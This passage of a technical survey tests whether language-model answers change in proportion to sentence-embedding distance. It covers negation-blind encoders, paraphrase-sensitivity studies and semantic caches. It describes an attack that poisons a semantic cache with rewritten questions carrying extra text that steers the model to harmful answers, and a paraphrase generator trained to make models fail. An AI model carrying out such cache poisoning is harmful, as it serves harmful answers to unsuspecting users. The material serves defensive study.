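A developer who wants to allow both right answers needs L ≥ 1/0.28, or about 3.6. A faithful rewrite with a cosine similarity of 0.87, close to the lowest in Frias's set, is 0.51 away from the original. The bound then allows a total variation of up to 1.8, which is no restriction because total variation cannot exceed 1. The chatbot could answer "no" to the original instruction and "yes" to the rewrite without violating the bound. The bound restricts only rewordings with a cosine similarity above 0.9608. Even the closest faithful rewrite, at 0.993, may change the output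 by a total variation of up to 0.42.

The calculation uses the similarity from the audited system's encoder, which did no better than chance on the balanced test. A stronger encoder might place the two instructions further apart. But a longer prompt around the instruction would probably bring them closer together, because the single changed word would be a smaller part of the text.

### Attempts to repair the distance

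Since the distance is the source of the problem, several groups have tried to improve it by training encoders on negation. In an early attempt, *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) built a set of about 69,000 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases, and used it to fine-tune a popular encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. They tested the new encoder, NegMPNet, on DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors. Each type of error in DEMETR gets a score for how strongly the similarity changes in response, on a scale where an unrelated translation scores about 1.

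Training made the encoder more sensitive to negation, whose score rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and to antonyms, whose score rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The score for replaced numbers rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, and the encoder became slightly less sensitive to replaced names, whose score fell from 0.12 to 0.04. A Lipschitz bound needs the encoder to separate all of these edits from the original text, because changing a name or dose can change the right answer as much as adding "not" can.

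To get more varied training data, Truong and colleagues had a language model write four kinds of negation and two hedged versions for each of 31,000 sentences, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". They then trained the same encoder to place the hedged versions near the original and the negations further away. On NevIR, where guessing gives 25%, the original encoder scored 8%, NegMPNet 18% and the new encoder, HedgeMPNet, 41%. Its average over four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54.

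One example suggests that HedgeMPNet's distances could make a Lipschitz bound useful. The original encoder placed "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (distance 0.62) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.66), so any L large enough to allow opposite answers to the first pair was vacuous for the second. With HedgeMPNet the distances are 1.10 and 0.55, so L = 0.91 allows opposite answers to the claim and its denial but limits the change between the two agreeing sentences to 0.50. This is a single example that the researchers chose, and HedgeMPNet still fails on most NevIR items, scoring 41%.

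Training on the hedging data teaches the encoder to place a softened sentence close to the original. This is sensible for predictions about going to school, but it may also make the encoder worse at detecting when a safety instruction is softened from "must" to "should", the type of edit that the drift guard handled worst. No one seems to have tested whether it does.

Improving an encoder's handling of negation usually lowers its performance on other tasks. On a standard search benchmark, scores fell from 43.1 to 36.1 for NegMPNet and to 35.8 for HedgeMPNet. Petcu and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they trained a separate encoder on NevIR. Its accuracy on negation rose from 12% after one round of training to 52% after 20, while its score on MS MARCO, a common search benchmark, fell from 0.35 to 0.06.

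Search performance may not matter to a developer who uses an encoder only to measure distances for a Lipschitz bound. The bound depends on how well the encoder ranks sentence pairs by similarity, and scores on tests of this fell less, from 80.3 to 77.6 for NegMPNet and 77.5 for HedgeMPNet. But the collapse on MS MARCO suggests that the training distorted many other distances as well.

Cao reweights the coordinates of the embedding instead of training the encoder further. The method gives more weight to the coordinates that do most to make a sentence score as more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation. Weights learned from only 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the average accuracy of the eight encoders on the rest of the test from 59% to 74%. On the STSB test, weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy from 77% to 82% but lowered the correlation with human ratings by about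 one point.

If we scale weighted embeddings back to length 1, they are the output of another encoder, so a Lipschitz bound can use them directly. Cao recommends applying the weights only to tasks where negation matters. This advice is harder to follow for a chatbot that receives all kinds of questions, because the developer has to choose one distance for all of them or decide in advance which questions depend on negation.

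Frias's attempts to repair the drift guard show why such improvements need testing on new text. Frias wrote down the success criteria in advance, fitted everything on the balanced pairs, and then tested on the guard's two sets of edits.

- Switching to mxbai, one of the two best encoders in the balanced test, gave a score of 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the one from the separate session, where 0.5 is chance.
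- A small model that took both the cosine similarity and the word overlap into account scored 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the separate one. Frias had predicted that it would pass.
- A model that reads both sentences and judges whether one contradicts the other scored 0.831 and then 0.533.

The correction for word overlap failed because the relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites had a word overlap with the original of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. Testing the correction only on the first set would have suggested that it worked.

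The contradiction model's failure is more surprising, because cross-encoders did well in the study by Petcu and colleagues. But one of the few that did badly there was also trained to detect contradictions. With only 10 faithful rewrites in the separate set, the confidence interval for Frias's result runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest real benefit is possible. The small set also makes the other two failures weaker evidence.

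### Paraphrases that end up too far apart

Encoders also make the opposite error and place true paraphrases far apart. This can't cause a model to violate a Lipschitz bound, but it loosens the bound for pairs that should have nearly identical outputs.

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used a language model, Gemma 3, to paraphrase the texts of standard embedding benchmarks, then compared each encoder's scores on the original and paraphrased texts. The correct answers stayed the same, so an encoder that captured only meaning would score equally well on both. They used 20 datasets in 25 languages and repeated the paraphrasing six times to see how much the results varied.

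The average score fell by 2.7 points out of 100 for the five encoders Frank and Afli tested in English, and by 1.2 points for the four they tested on the multilingual datasets. On nine English sets of sentence pairs with similarity ratings, the average drop was 3.9 points, with a drop of 10.5 points on one of them, STS12. Larger encoders did not lose less. Among three sizes of the same encoder, the smallest lost 4.2 points and the largest 5.0. The one English similarity set with long texts, averaging 461 words, showed no average loss. Frank and Afli suggest that each word has more influence on the embedding of a short sentence, so replacing one has a larger effect.

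Some of the drop may come from rewrites that changed the meaning. Language models rated the English paraphrases between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5 for similarity to the original, and no human checked them. In eight other languages, human ratings averaged 4.05. In an early analysis on one dataset, the drop was mostly larger for paraphrasing models that changed more words. That fits Frias's finding that cosine similarity tracks wording, but it would also happen if heavier rewriting lost more of the meaning.

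The study reports task scores rather than distances, so it doesn't show how far apart the paraphrases were. A drop of a few points means that the encoders still ranked most pairs sensibly, which is tolerable for search. The drop matters more for the Lipschitz bound, because a developer who sets the radius from paraphrases has to make it large enough to include the most distant ones.

The furthest of Frias's 15 faithful rewrites is 0.51 from its original. Under the calibration rule from the previous section, a radius of r = 0.51 would cover a new rewrite from the same source with a probability of at least 15/16. To limit the output change for these rewrites to 0.2, the developer sets L to 0.39. The drug reversal lies inside this radius, and the outputs for the original and reversed instructions may then differ by at most 0.11. A chatbot that satisfies this bound would have to give almost the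 same answer whether it is instructed to withhold the drug or to administer it.

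## Experiments on language models: does output change follow embedding distance?

Language models often react too strongly to harmless changes of wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model may produce very different distributions of answers to prompts that mean the same thing. Testing the bound requires measuring both these differences and the embedding distances for the same prompts.

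### Testing a model by querying it

Anyone who can send text to a model can test the bound, without access to its internals:

1. Write pairs of texts, or have another language model write them.
2. Run the sentence encoder on each text and compute the embedding distance d for each pair.
3. Send each text to the model many times and collect the answers.
4. Sort the answers into groups, such as "yes", "no" and "ask a doctor", and estimate the total variation D from how often each group occurs.
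5. Divide D by d.

The two ibuprofen wordings were 0.32 apart, so a total variation of 0.25 gives a ratio of 0.79. L must be at least as large as the largest ratio in the test, so this pair would refute a developer's claim that L = 0.5.

Passing the test only limits how common violations are likely to be. If a share p of all pairs violates the bound, the chance that n random pairs include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 random pairs without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs violate the bound. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows almost 1,000 violations per million pairs.

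The 3/n limit holds only for pairs drawn in the same way as the tested pairs, and some ways of drawing them make violations impossible. With all-MiniLM-L6 as the encoder and L = 1, for example, unrelated pairs will always pass because the bound doesn't restrict them. A tester should count only pairs closer than 1/L.

### Searching for violations

Random pairs can also miss unusual wordings that a determined user would find. A tester can search for these wordings instead, which finds violations faster, but the 3/n limit no longer applies.

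In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to paraphrase factual questions. The generator earned a reward when a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, accepted its paraphrase as equivalent and a question-answering model then got the answer wrong. Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording and counted how many it got wrong after an equivalent paraphrase. The table gives their results on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

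| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

The researchers switched off random sampling in the answering models, so each model gave one fixed answer per question. The output distance between a right answer and a wrong one is therefore 1. Every failure in the table would violate any Lipschitz bound that limits the pair's output distance to less than 1.

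These rates depend on how the generator writes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-3B failed after 33% of attempts by an untrained generator and 48% by the trained one. A much larger untrained generator, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as the trained one. All the generators had instructions to expose the model's weaknesses with devices such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the rates don't measure how often models fail on normally worded questions.

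Failures also cluster on certain questions. If GPT-5's 9.9% failure rate were spread evenly across questions, at least one of five paraphrases would cause a failure on 41% of them, but the observed share was 26%. After several paraphrases of a question have caused no failure, trying a different question is therefore more productive than rewording the same one again.

Some of the failures may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. DeepSeek-V3, the judge, accepted 87% of the trained generator's first paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. A paraphrase that the judge wrongly accepts is more likely to change the answer. GPT-5 failed on only 6% of the TruthfulQA questions, so such paraphrases could account for much of its failure rate.

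Counting only questions that the model first got right also favours the original wording, since the model may have been lucky with it. Another experiment, which avoids this, gave Qwen3-8B up to eight paraphrases of each question in SimpleQuestions. The model answered 41% of the questions correctly in at least one wording but only 11% in all of them. After fine-tuning on the generator's paraphrases, it was more consistent, answering 19% correctly in all wordings, but the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell to 36%.

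### Noise in the measured outputs

Total variation measured from sampled answers is too high on average. If a model answers "yes" half of the time to both wordings of a yes-or-no question, the true distance is 0, but the distance measured from 100 answers to each wording averages 0.06. With ten equally likely answers instead of two, it averages 0.17.

Dividing by the embedding distance amplifies sampling noise for close pairs, and taking the largest ratio picks out the pairs with the most noise. In a test of 1,000 pairs, each 0.32 apart and with the same two equally likely answers, we would expect the largest measured total variation to be about 0.23. The ratio would be about 0.7, so a model whose behaviour never changed would appear to violate a Lipschitz bound of L = 0.5.

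A tester can guard against this by requiring a margin. With two possible answers, about 370 samples of each wording keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence for one pair chosen in advance. Keeping it below 0.1 for all 1,000 pairs at once takes about 1,060 samples of each wording, or 2.1 million answers in total. The tester can use fewer samples by first looking for suspicious pairs with a few samples each, then testing the worst ones again with fresh samples.

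Running the same prompt several times shows how much a model's output varies when the wording doesn't change. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured this for language models that grade other models' answers. At a temperature close to 0, five runs with the same prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39. A tester who compared single answers to two wordings at that temperature could easily mistake sampling variation for an effect of the wording.

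When the provider reveals next-word probabilities, reading them directly removes the sampling noise for one-word answers. Yu and colleagues removed it by always taking the top answer, but that turns the graded bound back into a yes-or-no relation.

### Scoring the answers

The output distance also depends on how the tester decides whether two answers are the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* compared seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It attributes much of the apparent sensitivity to crude scoring, such as exact matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently. When a language model judged the answers instead, the results varied substantially less between prompts.

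Two medical questions in *Metric-Fair Prompting* show how much the required L can depend on the way outputs are compared. The patients have nearly identical histories, and the questions have a cosine similarity of 0.9612, so their embeddings are 0.28 apart. The right answer to both is an adverse effect of the anaesthetic, but it is option A in one question and option D in the other. Comparing the letters gives a model that answers both correctly an output distance of 1, which requires L to be at least 3.6. Comparing the content of the answers gives an output distance of 0. The paper's prompt, which includes a Lipschitz-style constraint, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on an American medical exam from 68% to 84%. The paper doesn't report output distances, so the improvement doesn't show that the model obeyed the constraint. Reading two related questions together may have helped on its own.

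Comparing the answers with a sentence encoder is circular. The audited encoder placed the "withhold" and "administer" instructions 0.28 apart. If a chatbot simply restates the instruction it received, its two replies are opposites, so the output distance should be 1 and the ratio of output distance to input distance should be 3.6. If the tester measures the replies with the same encoder, their distance is also 0.28 and the ratio is 1. The encoder's blindness to negation makes the inputs look too similar and also hides the difference between the outputs. A different encoder helps only if it doesn't share this fault, and most encoders do.

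A language model acting as judge avoids this particular circularity, but its verdicts depend on how the tester words the judging prompt, as the results of Subasic and colleagues show below. For questions with short factual answers, it is safer to compare the answer itself, such as the drug, number or name, with a list of accepted forms.

### Distances in the model's own hidden states

Few experiments have compared output changes with distances between inputs, and most of those use vectors from inside the tested model. Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every word piece in the text, and researchers often use the last piece's vector to represent the whole text. Fu and Barez (*Same Question, Different Words*, 2025) and Liu and Chu (*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, 2026) did this, as did Yu and colleagues in part of their study. Subasic and colleagues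 used a separate sentence encoder, as the Lipschitz bound requires.

| Study | Where the distance comes from | Models tested | Measure of output change | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Barez | Hidden states, layer 20 of 40 | Llama-2-13b-chat | Drop in a quality score | Spearman correlation 0.36 |
| Liu and Chu | Hidden states, every layer | 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters | Change in the log-probability of one next word | Positive within each model family |
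| Yu and colleagues | Hidden states, layer 18 of 36 | Qwen2.5-3B | Right or wrong answer | No coefficient |
| Subasic and colleagues | Separate encoder (Sentence-BERT) | Five models acting as judges | Agreement between verdicts | Pearson correlation −0.11 |

Fu and Barez took 100 user requests, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. Llama-2-13b-chat answered all of them, and a reward model (a network trained to rate answers) scored the replies for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. For each request, the researchers picked the paraphrase with the lowest-scoring reply. The further its hidden state was from the original request's, the more the score tended to drop (Spearman correlation 0.36, p < 0.05).

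The correlation of 0.36 is modest. It corresponds to about 13% of the variance in ranks, and with 100 requests its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Because each request contributes only its worst paraphrase, the correlation doesn't show that the most distant of a request's ten paraphrases gets the worst reply. The worst paraphrases were further from the original than two paraphrases of the same request typically were from each other, but the original may be far from all its paraphrases. The quality score also misses changes that the bound would count, since two replies can give opposite advice and earn the same reward.

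The researchers also used this result to train models. They perturbed the hidden states as much as they could without much harm to the model's predictions, then trained the model to answer well despite the perturbation. This raised the worst-case win rate against GPT-4's answers by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Making a model less sensitive to changes in its hidden states therefore seems to help slightly with real paraphrases.

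Liu and Chu explain sensitivity to wording with an inequality that resembles the Lipschitz bound. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states at some layer for two wordings, let Δh = h₁ − h₀, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to the next word y. They derive the inequality in three steps.

1. A Taylor expansion writes the change in log-probability as the gradient at h₀ times the step Δh, plus a remainder:

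log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) = ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh + O(‖Δh‖²).

2. If the two hidden states are close, the remainder is small, and Liu and Chu drop it.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖, approximately.

The length of the gradient takes the place of L, but it varies with the prompt and the layer, whereas L in the Lipschitz bound is one number for all inputs. The approximation can also be far off. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible outputs and h is the difference between their scores, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). At h₀ = 6, the model answers "yes" with probability 99.75%, and the gradient of the log-probability of "yes" is 0.0025. For a second wording with h₁ = −6, the formula limits the change in that log-probability to 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03,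 but the actual change is 6. A valid bound would need the largest gradient anywhere on the line between the two hidden states, including at points that no prompt produces. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

Liu and Chu applied the formula to 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, using 12 templates that ask the same thing in different ways, such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states for two templates grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound on the output change rose from layer to layer. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, images of the same class moved closer together over most of the network. They conclude that language models disperse inputs with the same meaning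 instead of clustering them.

The comparison is unclear because the image vectors were scaled to length 1, which limits distances to 2, while the language models' hidden states were not, as a distance of 70 shows. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, so some of the growth in distance may reflect longer vectors rather than a wider angle between them. Cain's work on changes of coordinates also showed that raw distances inside a network are partly arbitrary.

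The evidence that the limit predicts real sensitivity is weak. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also changed their answers more often between templates. But each family has only two or three models, which is too few to establish a trend, since a straight line fits any two points.

In a more direct experiment, they ran the model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other wording, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability between two wordings fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through. A gap of 2.49 is a factor of 12 in probability, which could take an answer from 60% to 5%, while a gap of 0.73 would take it from 60% to 29%. The experiment confirms that differences in hidden states cause the differences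 in output, which was expected because the model computes its output from its hidden states. It doesn't show that the output change is proportional to the embedding distance.

Yu and colleagues measured the distance between the hidden states of each question and its paraphrase, both with and without the model's answers attached. When the paraphrase led to a wrong answer, the distance with answers tended to be larger than the distance without them. When the answer stayed correct, the distance with answers was about equal or smaller. They take this as evidence that responses can drift even when the questions are similar.

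The method almost guarantees a pattern like this, because a wrong answer usually has different words from the right one, and the hidden state of the last word piece depends strongly on the words just before it. Testing the Lipschitz bound requires the distance between the questions alone, but the researchers don't report how well that distance separates the failures from the successes.

### Distances from a separate sentence encoder

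The study by Subasic and colleagues comes closest to testing the bound. They took existing prompts that ask a language model to grade an answer, and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each. For example, one version asks "Is the response understandable?" and another asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Human annotators rated how well the paired prompts matched in the task they asked for, giving an average of 76 out of 100. Five models then graded material from 12 datasets under each wording, at a temperature close to 0.

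The models' verdicts changed a lot when the instructions were reworded. The main reported kappa for agreement between wordings is 0.24, and a breakdown by type of judge gives an average of 0.40, against 0.89 for identical prompts. Ten human annotators who graded under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so people were also inconsistent across wordings, but much less so than the models.

How stable the verdicts appear across wordings depends on the measure. On yes-or-no tasks, kappa was 0.21, but the original prompt's verdict matched the majority verdict of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, so it is a poor substitute for total variation.

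Subasic and colleagues did not find that prompts with more similar embeddings produced more similar verdicts. If anything, the verdicts on more similar prompts agreed slightly less. The Pearson correlation between average similarity and agreement was −0.11 (p = 0.157), and the Spearman correlation was −0.15 (p = 0.022).

The prompt pairs in this study had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, so their distances ranged only from 0.32 to 0.40. Even if output change were proportional to distance, it would be only 26% larger for the furthest pair than for the closest. Suppose the correlation between distance and output change were 0.5 over the whole range, from close paraphrases to unrelated sentences, and the distances had a standard deviation of 0.3. Within the study, the standard deviation is probably about 0.02, and the usual correction for a restricted range gives an expected correlation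 of about 0.04. Detecting a correlation that small reliably would take about 5,000 independent pairs.

Differences between models add more scatter. All five models received the same prompts for grading the correctness of an answer, so the embedding distances between prompts were also the same. But agreement between the wordings was 0.20 for Qwen3-VL and 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. In a Lipschitz bound, L can differ between models, so each model should be analysed separately.

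A correlation also doesn't show whether the bound holds. A model that always gives the same verdict satisfies the bound but shows no correlation. If output changes were exactly proportional to distance but ten times larger than the bound allows, the correlation would be perfect and the bound would be violated. The bound depends on the ratio D/d, which Subasic and colleagues don't report, though their numbers allow a rough estimate. At a temperature near 0, a changed verdict gives an output distance of about 1. At embedding distances of 0.32 to 0.40, this requires L of at least 2.5 to 3.2. At L = 3.2, the bound doesn't restrict any of the prompt pairs in the study.

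The true required L is probably higher, because in use each prompt also contains the text to be graded, which is the same for every wording and would bring the embeddings closer together. A higher temperature would make the verdicts less extreme and lower the required L, but no one seems to have measured this.

The researchers cite poor agreement between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o on grading summaries as evidence that newer models have the same problem. But two models can disagree with each other even if each is consistent across wordings. Yu and colleagues' results for GPT-5 are better evidence on recent models, and its failure rate was much lower than that of the smaller models.

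### A yes-or-no test for comparison

A simpler alternative, which doesn't measure distance between inputs, is to change a prompt in ways that should not matter and check whether the answer stays the same. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions. Some versions paraphrased the problem, reordered its facts, shortened it, or presented it as an exam question or a business task. The researchers scored each solution's similarity to a reference solution and called a model stable on a version if the score changed by less than 0.05.

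The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, passed in 79.6% of cases, and Hermes-4-70B passed in 50.7%. These percentages correspond to 152 cases (19 problems in eight versions each), including the unchanged version of each problem. Another version adds a contrast with a different scenario, and the researchers say it does not strictly preserve the meaning. It lowered scores the most, by up to 0.45. A graded bound would allow a larger change for that version than for a light paraphrase, but the yes-or-no test uses a threshold of 0.05 for both.

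The test has the circularity described above, because the similarity score is the cosine between embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6. A solution with a wrong final number can have nearly the same embedding as the correct one. Stability also did not indicate quality. Among the four Hermes and Qwen3 models, the most stable, Qwen3-30B, had the lowest similarity to the reference solutions (0.514), and the least stable, Hermes-4-70B, had the highest (0.667).

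### Why the correlations are weak

The narrow range of distances is enough to explain the result with the separate encoder. Adding more distant pairs would almost certainly raise the correlation, because unrelated questions have unrelated answers, but only close pairs provide useful evidence for the bound.

The distance measure is probably also part of the problem. Frias found that cosine similarity mostly tracks shared wording, and the judge prompts were deliberately reworded, with an average word overlap of 0.38. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in their similarity may therefore be a poor measure of differences in meaning. A better encoder could rank the pairs differently, but none of these studies compares encoders.

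Several results suggest that language models don't respond to changes in wording in proportion to the change in meaning. Liu and Chu changed one to three words in a prompt, using either typos or synonyms, and the typos moved the hidden states further. A typo usually preserves the meaning and changes only a character or two, so neither distance in meaning nor edit distance, which some researchers recommend for text, would predict this. Liu and Chu attribute the larger shift to misspellings disrupting how models split text into word pieces.

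They also found that the template explained more of the variation in the models' word scores than the question did in nine of the 11 models. The word scores somewhat overstate the effect on behaviour, because raising them all by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liang (2026) reports in *Prompt Lexical Sensitivity* that models are more sensitive to changes in rare words and in prompts with complex syntax. Sentence encoders aren't trained to measure word rarity or syntactic complexity.

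Larger models were more sensitive in Liang's results, but GPT-5 was much more stable than the small models in the tests by Yu and colleagues. *Measuring LLMs Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (2026) attributes stability more to alignment training and reasoning design than to size. If training matters this much, the weak correlations in today's models don't rule out a future model that satisfies a useful bound.

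An experiment to separate these explanations would need pairs at many distances below about 0.5, with similar word overlap at each distance, and several encoders. It would estimate the full distribution of answers for each wording, with identical prompts as a baseline, and report the largest ratio D/d for each model. It would also include reversals, so that a model couldn't pass by ignoring the decisive word. With 1,000 pairs and the margin of 0.1 from above, this would take about 2 million answers per model, which is feasible for short answers from a small model. A result without violations would support the 3/n limit only for those kinds of pairs, and a guarantee for all inputs would require a proof.

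## Evidence from deployed systems: semantic caches

Some software already relies on close questions having the same answer. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses them, which saves the cost and delay of running the model again. When a question arrives, the cache takes these steps:

1. It runs a sentence encoder on the question.
2. It finds the stored question with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.
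3. If the similarity is above a threshold, it returns the stored answer (a hit).
4. Otherwise it sends the question to the model, returns the model's answer and stores both (a miss).

According to *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026), Amazon's recipe for its ElastiCache service embeds the latest messages of a conversation as one string and applies a single similarity threshold. The cache in Frias's survey has a default threshold of 0.80. In *Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, who built a competing cache, say that semantic caching could cut delay a hundredfold and cost tenfold, but that existing caches are too unreliable for production.

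A semantic cache returns the same answer to every question within a fixed embedding distance of a stored question, so L = 0 within that radius. For a threshold of 0.97, the radius is 0.24. If "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" lies 0.2 from the same question about paracetamol, as we supposed earlier, then someone who asks about ibuprofen after someone else has asked about paracetamol gets the answer "yes". When a cache returns a wrong answer because two questions are a distance d apart, any model that answers both correctly must have L ≥ 1/d. The cache's error rate therefore shows how often such pairs occur in the questions people ask.

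### One threshold for all questions

Schroeder and colleagues introduced their system as VectorQ in *Adaptive Semantic Prompt Caching with VectorQ* (2025) and later renamed it vCache. They tested it by replaying 45,000 classification tasks, 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 queries from a search log. GPT-4.1-nano generated the chat prompts as variants of about 3,500 real ones, so they contain far more paraphrases than ordinary traffic would.

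Correct matches had a mean similarity of 0.84 and incorrect matches 0.85. The best threshold varied from 0.71 to 1.0 across stored prompts. One prompt's answer was reusable up to an embedding distance of 0.76, while another's was reusable only for nearly identical text. The two means may be so close partly because they combine prompts with such different thresholds.

A very strict threshold doesn't remove the errors. At 0.99, Schroeder and colleagues measured wrong answers on 1.7% of prompts. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed the same three streams and two others in which the mix of questions changes over time. In the worst run at 0.99, 2.6% of all queries got a wrong answer. At that threshold, no stream had hits on more than about a third of its queries, so at least 8% of the hits in that run were wrong. In each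 wrong hit, the new question and the cached one are at most 0.14 apart, so L would have to be at least 7.

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* that loosening a semantic cache's threshold causes more errors, while tightening it further makes the cache accept little beyond exact repeats.

The right threshold also depends on the traffic. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of the valid matches and 5% of the invalid ones. If half of the candidate matches are valid, about 5% of the hits are wrong. If only a tenth are valid, a third of the hits are wrong, even with the same encoder and threshold. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, attribute part of the gap between an encoder's test results and its performance in use to this share of valid matches, and no choice of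 threshold closes that part of the gap. They also found that the encoders that rank pairs best are often the worst at a fixed threshold.

*KGCache* (2026) shows the same dependence for a cache that reuses the facts retrieved for a question and leaves the model to write the answer. On the WebQSP question set, the reused facts first differed from freshly retrieved ones at a similarity of 0.90. On CWQ, they differed at every threshold that produced hits. With thresholds of 0.90 for WebQSP and 0.95 for CWQ, the accuracy score still stayed within 1.2 points of running without a cache, so some differences in input have little effect on the output.

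Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that a similarity threshold can fail even for a single stored question. A new question is valid here if the stored answer fully satisfies it. If some invalid question is at least as similar to the stored one as some valid question is, every threshold that accepts the valid question also accepts the invalid one. Setting a separate threshold for each stored question therefore doesn't prevent the failure.

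They extend this to every method that uses only the embeddings. Let Y be whether a hit is valid, X the text of both questions and the stored answer, and Z the two embeddings. Then

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z),

where I(Y; Z) is the information that the embeddings carry about validity. If the encoder has discarded something in the text that bears on validity, the last term is positive and no function of the two embeddings can recover the loss. The equation doesn't show how large the loss is. Frias's balanced test, where the two best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, suggests that embeddings keep more of this information than a similarity threshold can use.

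In one of their examples, a cache stores "the Matterhorn" as the answer to a question about the highest mountain in the Alps, and the next user asks the same question. The distance between the two questions is 0, but the hit is invalid because the stored answer is wrong, so the encoder did not cause the error.

### A decision rule for each stored prompt

vCache gives each stored prompt its own rule, which it learns from use. Cui and colleagues describe the method in detail:

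1. Whenever vCache sends a question to the model, it compares the new answer with the stored answer of the nearest prompt. It records the similarity s and whether the stored answer would have been correct.
2. From these records it fits a curve for that stored prompt, Pr(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(s − θ))). The value θ is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half of the time, and γ sets how steeply the probability rises around it.
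3. Because a few records determine the curve poorly, vCache uses a cautious lower estimate α of the probability.
4. With a permitted error rate δ, it returns the stored answer with probability δ/(1 − α), or always if this exceeds 1. Otherwise it asks the model, which yields another record.

vCache reuses a stored answer with probability δ/(1 − α), capped at 1, where α is the chance that the stored answer is correct. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most δ/(1 − α) × (1 − α) = δ. With δ = 1%, vCache reuses the answer one time in ten when α = 0.9, and always when α is 0.99 or more.

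The resulting guarantee limits the probability of a wrong answer to at most δ for each incoming prompt. It requires the prompts to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the true probability of a correct reuse to follow a curve of the assumed shape. The second assumption implies that reuse gets safer as similarity rises. Frias's drug instructions are a small counterexample, since the instruction with its meaning reversed scored 0.96 and a faithful rewrite scored about 0.87.

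Even when both assumptions hold, vCache's guarantee is about the average over prompts that might arrive. Suppose 99 in 100 questions with a similarity of 0.98 to the stored ibuprofen question are rewordings of it, and the other one is about warfarin. The stored answer is right 99% of the time, so with δ = 1% and enough records, vCache always reuses it. Everyone who asks about warfarin gets the wrong answer, and the guarantee still holds. A Lipschitz bound applies to every pair of prompts, including the ibuprofen and warfarin questions.

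The difference matters most when someone deliberately looks for the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues study attackers who combine a rewrite of a common question with extra text that leads the model to a harmful answer. The extra text barely moves the embedding, so the cache later returns the harmful answer to people who ask the common question. The first assumption excludes such attackers. The defence Zhang and colleagues propose deletes parts of each stored question and checks whether the rest matches the new question better. It blocked 82% to 98% of the poisoned entries while rejecting 5% of legitimate ones.

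### How much of the permitted error caches use

Cui and colleagues found that vCache stayed well within its permitted error on the three shuffled streams. Their error rate is a share of all queries, including misses, which never count as errors because the model answers them afresh. Dividing the error rate by the hit rate gives the share of hits that returned a wrong answer. The table also shows the hit rate of Surplus, the cache they propose.

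| Stream | Permitted error | vCache hit rate | Permitted error used by vCache | Wrong among vCache's hits | Surplus hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.5% | 8.4% | 14% | 0.9% | 22.1% |
| Chat | 1% | 16.4% | 12% | 0.7% | 25.5% |
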